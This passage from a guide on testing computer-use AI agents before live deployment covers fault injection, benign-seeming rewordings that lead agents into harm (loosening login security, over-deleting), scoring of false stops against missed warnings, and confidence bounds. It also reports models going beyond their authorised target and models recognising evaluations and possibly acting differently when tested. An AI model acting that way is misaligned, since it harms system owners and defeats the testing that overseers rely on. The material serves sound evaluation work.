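A larger model may not handle tool faults any better. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo and Owotogbe, 2026) compared two sizes of one open model, the larger with six times as many parameters. Faults cut the average score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger model kept no greater share of its score than the smaller one. Part of the drop was unavoidable, because many of the faults were permanent and no agent can finish a job whose only tool is broken.

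All these agents used models that newer ones have overtaken, so an owner should not rely on the rates. The finding that agents struggle with plausible but wrong data is better supported, because the *AgentAbstain* tests found the same weakness with conflicting evidence. *AgentHijack* (2026) suggests more faults to test on a desktop, including a minimised window, a changed screen resolution and an accidental touch.

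### Harmless requests that lead to harm

An agent can also do damage when the system works perfectly and the request sounds innocent. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces AutoElicit, a tool that searches for such requests. Given an ordinary computer task, a language model proposes a plausible harm and a small change of wording that might cause it. The tool runs the agent on the new wording, has another model judge the run, and revises the wording up to ten times. It rejects any wording that asks for the harm or that a real user would be unlikely to write.

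In one task, an agent had to set up a restricted account for remote logins. When the task was reworded slightly, the agent turned on password logins for the whole machine, which made every account easier to attack. Vague requests to clean up led agents to delete too much.

Jones and colleagues produced 361 starting points from 66 tasks. With Claude 4.5 Haiku, the tool found a harmful run for up to 73% of the starting points it tried on operating-system tasks and up to 61% on tasks involving several applications. With OpenAI's Operator, it did so for up to 82% and 68%. Claude 4.5 Opus did harm in about 86% of a smaller sample of 120, so the more capable model was no safer. The researchers then gave 117 human-verified wordings to seven other agents, three times each. Depending on the agent, between 35% and 54% of the wordings led to harm at least once.

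These figures measure how easily a persistent search finds a harmful wording, not how often ordinary requests go wrong. A harm that occurs in one run in ten has a 65% chance of turning up at least once in ten attempts, even if the wording makes no difference. For Haiku and Operator, the researchers kept only tasks whose original wording had caused no harm in five runs, but five clean runs are compatible with a harm rate as high as 45%. The automatic judge also overcounted harms. People who checked a sample of the harms it reported confirmed about 80% of them.

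A persistent search can help an owner find dangerous wordings before a clerk types one. Generating the 361 starting points cost only a few hundred dollars. The wholesaler could start from requests its clerks make, such as "clear the old items from the payment queue", and run variations of them on its replica.

### Scoring what the agent did

For each test, the owner records whether the system was inside its design envelope and whether the agent proceeded or stopped.

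| State of the system | Agent proceeded | Agent stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the envelope | Right choice, if the result is correct | False stop, and a clerk does the work |
| Outside the envelope | Missed warning, with possible harm | Right choice, if the agent left a safe state |

Suppose two agents attempt 200 tasks, and in 20 of them the system is outside its operating limits and nobody could complete the task properly. Both agents complete every ordinary task.

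| Agent | Inside: proceeded | Inside: stopped | Outside: proceeded | Outside: stopped | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, which never stops | 180 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 90% |
| B, which stops when in doubt | 171 | 9 | 2 | 18 | 85.5% |

Agent A has the higher task success because the score counts B's nine false stops as failures but doesn't reflect that A missed 20 warnings and B missed only two. If the marking program accepts any payment that reaches the queue, A scores 100%. A company that chose or trained agents by this score would end up with agents that don't stop for warnings.

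Costs give a better comparison. If a stop takes £5 of a clerk's time and a wrong payment costs £500 to put right, A costs £10,000 over the 200 tasks and B costs £1,135. But the test contains far more abnormal states than ordinary work does. If a company handles 2,000 tasks a day and the system is outside its envelope for one task in 1,000, A costs £1,000 a day and B about £610, of which about £500 comes from false stops. At one task in 5,000, A costs £200 and B about £520. The owner therefore needs the two error rates separately, so that it can combine them with its own costs and its own estimate of how often the system is outside its envelope.

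Silent failures need to be counted separately because they may not show up in the two-by-two table. An agent may proceed correctly on a healthy system, enter one wrong digit and report success. It may also stop correctly but report that nothing has changed when the system has saved half the transaction. To find these cases, a program has to compare the final database with both the expected one and the agent's report. People learn of an open failure the same day but may not discover a silent one until a supplier complains.

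### How much 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the agent passes all n of its tests. If the trials are independent and its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance is 5%, since any higher rate would make a clean record even less likely. For small p, the bound is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

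If an agent completes 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1%. At 2,000 tasks a day, a 1% rate would mean 20 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to establish that. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take about 6,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in the original 300 would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

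The same arithmetic applies to suppliers' results. OpenAI tested whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. That is a big improvement, but GPT-6 Astra's true rate could still be above zero, and how far above depends on the number of cases. It could still be as high as 6% if there were 50 cases, or 0.1% if there were 3,000.

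Trials should cover whole tasks. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish only 36% of 50-step tasks, if the steps fail independently. To finish 95% of them, it would have to get each step right 99.9% of the time.

The formula 3/n also assumes that each trial is an independent sample of the work the agent will do, which is rarely true of test cases. Xu ran 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems, but they all came from 24 cases and 42 distinct actions. Xu warns that this repetition limits what the totals can prove. Testers usually write a few templates and vary the names and amounts. The agent then passes or fails every version of a template together, depending on whether it reads the template correctly.

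Statisticians correct for correlation between trials of the same case by using an effective sample size, n / (1 + (m − 1)r), where n is the total number of trials, m is the number of trials per case, and r is the correlation. If 30 invoices are each run ten times, n is 300 and m is 10, so the effective sample size is 300 / (1 + 9r).

| Correlation between runs of one invoice | Effective number of trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures allowed per day, at 2,000 tasks |
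|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% | 20 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.5% | 110 |
| 1 | 30 | 10% | 200 |

If the test produces no failures, the owner can't use it to estimate the correlation, so it is safer to count invoices rather than runs. Trials can also share other causes, such as the same supplier, the same day or the same flaw in the replica. A good result under one condition doesn't count towards another. If the wholesaler divides 300 trials among the seven faults, each fault gets about 43, and with no failures the upper bound on the failure rate for each fault is 7%.

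### What public benchmarks add

Published benchmarks are free and can help a system's owner choose a model. The most demanding general test of computer use is probably *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each. In one, the agent is filing an expense claim through a legacy reimbursement portal when a new email changes what it has to do.

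Each job in the benchmark has about 27 requirements. The partial score gives credit for each one the agent meets, while the strict score counts only jobs where the agent meets all of them.

| Agent | Partial score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, in the original study | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.9% | 36.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% |
| Simular's Sai | 73.0% | 28.25% |
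| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | |

The Fable scores are Anthropic's own, as reproduced by Vellum. The leaderboard site Steel.dev lists the other two recent results and explains that the rows aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic changed some tasks and the grading, and OpenAI used a subset of tasks that run offline. Still, results with partial scores above 70% have strict scores of 28% to 42%. Claude Fable 5's 86% on the older OSWorld-Verified came from much shorter tasks. For a payment, the strict score matters more, since an agent that gets 26 of 27 details right may have entered the wrong account number.

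In the original study, agents lost track of constraints, missed information that arrived during the job, guessed when they could have asked, and skipped the final check. They rarely had trouble clicking or typing. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and repairing their own mistakes. Newer models complete about twice as many jobs, so they must have improved on some of these weaknesses.

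Results are similar for business software. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% on a test of business automation in Anthropic's November launch comparison.

No public benchmark appears to run on real mainframe software or a working plant's control system. *LegacyWorld* uses real Windows programs, and *World of Workflows* uses a real copy of ServiceNow. UI-CUBE imitates SAP and Workday screens, *PLCWorld* simulates its plant, and the legacy portal in *OSWorld 2.0* is one of 31 self-hosted websites. *OSWorld 2.0* explains that companies seldom share real workflows, which often involve sensitive data and proprietary tools. An organization that owns a mainframe therefore has to build its own test of how well agents handle it.

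### Agents that recognise a test

A test is a poor guide if the agent behaves differently because it is being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which describes the models' abilities and risks, reports significant rates of evaluation awareness (recognising that they are being tested) and of reasoning about how they will be graded. Such a model might be more careful during the test than at work, or try to do whatever the grader seems to want.

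A replica can contain many clues that the agent is being tested, such as a supplier called TEST LTD, amounts that are all round numbers, or a fault in every third task. The wholesaler can remove many of these clues by copying real records, changing names and account numbers consistently, and leaving most tasks free of faults. Searching the agent's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test also helps, but the agent may not write down everything that affects its choices.

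The wholesaler can also run the same faults twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once without, to measure how much the signs change the agent's behaviour. If the agent stopped at 18 of 20 faults with the signs and 11 of 20 without them, the lower figure would be the better guide to its behaviour at work. Equal figures would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the agent might have recognised both versions as tests.

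An agent may also mistake a live system for a test copy and delete records it would otherwise have left alone. Its instructions should therefore state plainly when the system is live.

### Running beside the clerks

In the fourth stage, the agent reads the live system and writes down what it would do, while the clerks do the real work. The records, traffic and interruptions are now real. This is the best stage for measuring the rate of false stops, because the system is in its usual mix of states. If the agent stops much less often at real oddities than it did at similar ones on the replica, it may have recognized that the replica was a test.

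However, the agent never receives the results of its own actions. The test can't show how it would handle a lost payment confirmation, for example, because it never sends the payment. In a job with several steps, the agent bases its second proposal on the first having taken effect, but the live record shows what the clerk did instead. The comparison is therefore reliable for the first step and less so for each later one. It also doesn't reveal the side effects that the agent's actions would have had.

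An agent with read-only access can still cause harm. Opening a record may lock it, and frequent queries can slow an old system, so the rate limits should already be in force. In a plant, the agent should work from exported data, which fits the joint guidance from CISA and its partners.

The wholesaler's clerks make about 1,000 payments a month. If the agent proposed the right action for all of them, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.3%, or three payments a month. But a month has only one month end, so the sample for that condition would be one.

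### Limited live access

In the last stage, the agent makes real payments, and the owner can see their side effects for the first time, including those that appear overnight. No affordable test can rule out a rare failure, so the adapter enforces limits that cap the possible loss. For example, it might allow 20 payments a day of no more than £500 each, only to suppliers who would return a duplicate payment, and only while someone who can repair a mistake is at work. The agent could then misdirect at most £10,000 a day, whatever its failure rate.

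Each morning a clerk compares the previous day's payments with the bank statement and the database. The wholesaler can also plant a few harmless faults, such as an unapproved invoice that the adapter would block anyway. These are harder for the agent to recognise as tests because they arrive among real work.

At 20 a day, 300 payments take 15 working days, which can fall entirely between two month ends. The owner can extend the stage to include a month end, or keep the agent from running at month ends until it has been tested at one. Raising the cap from £500 to £5,000 begins a new test, and the clean record on small payments doesn't count towards it, because larger payments may need a second approval or open a screen the agent has never used.

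Teams should retest the agent on the replica with the full list of faults after a new model, a security patch or a menu change. AWS recommends injecting faults on a regular schedule even when nothing has changed, and holding quarterly game days, in which staff rehearse their response to a failure. It warns that without rehearsals, staff first try their fallback procedures during a real incident.
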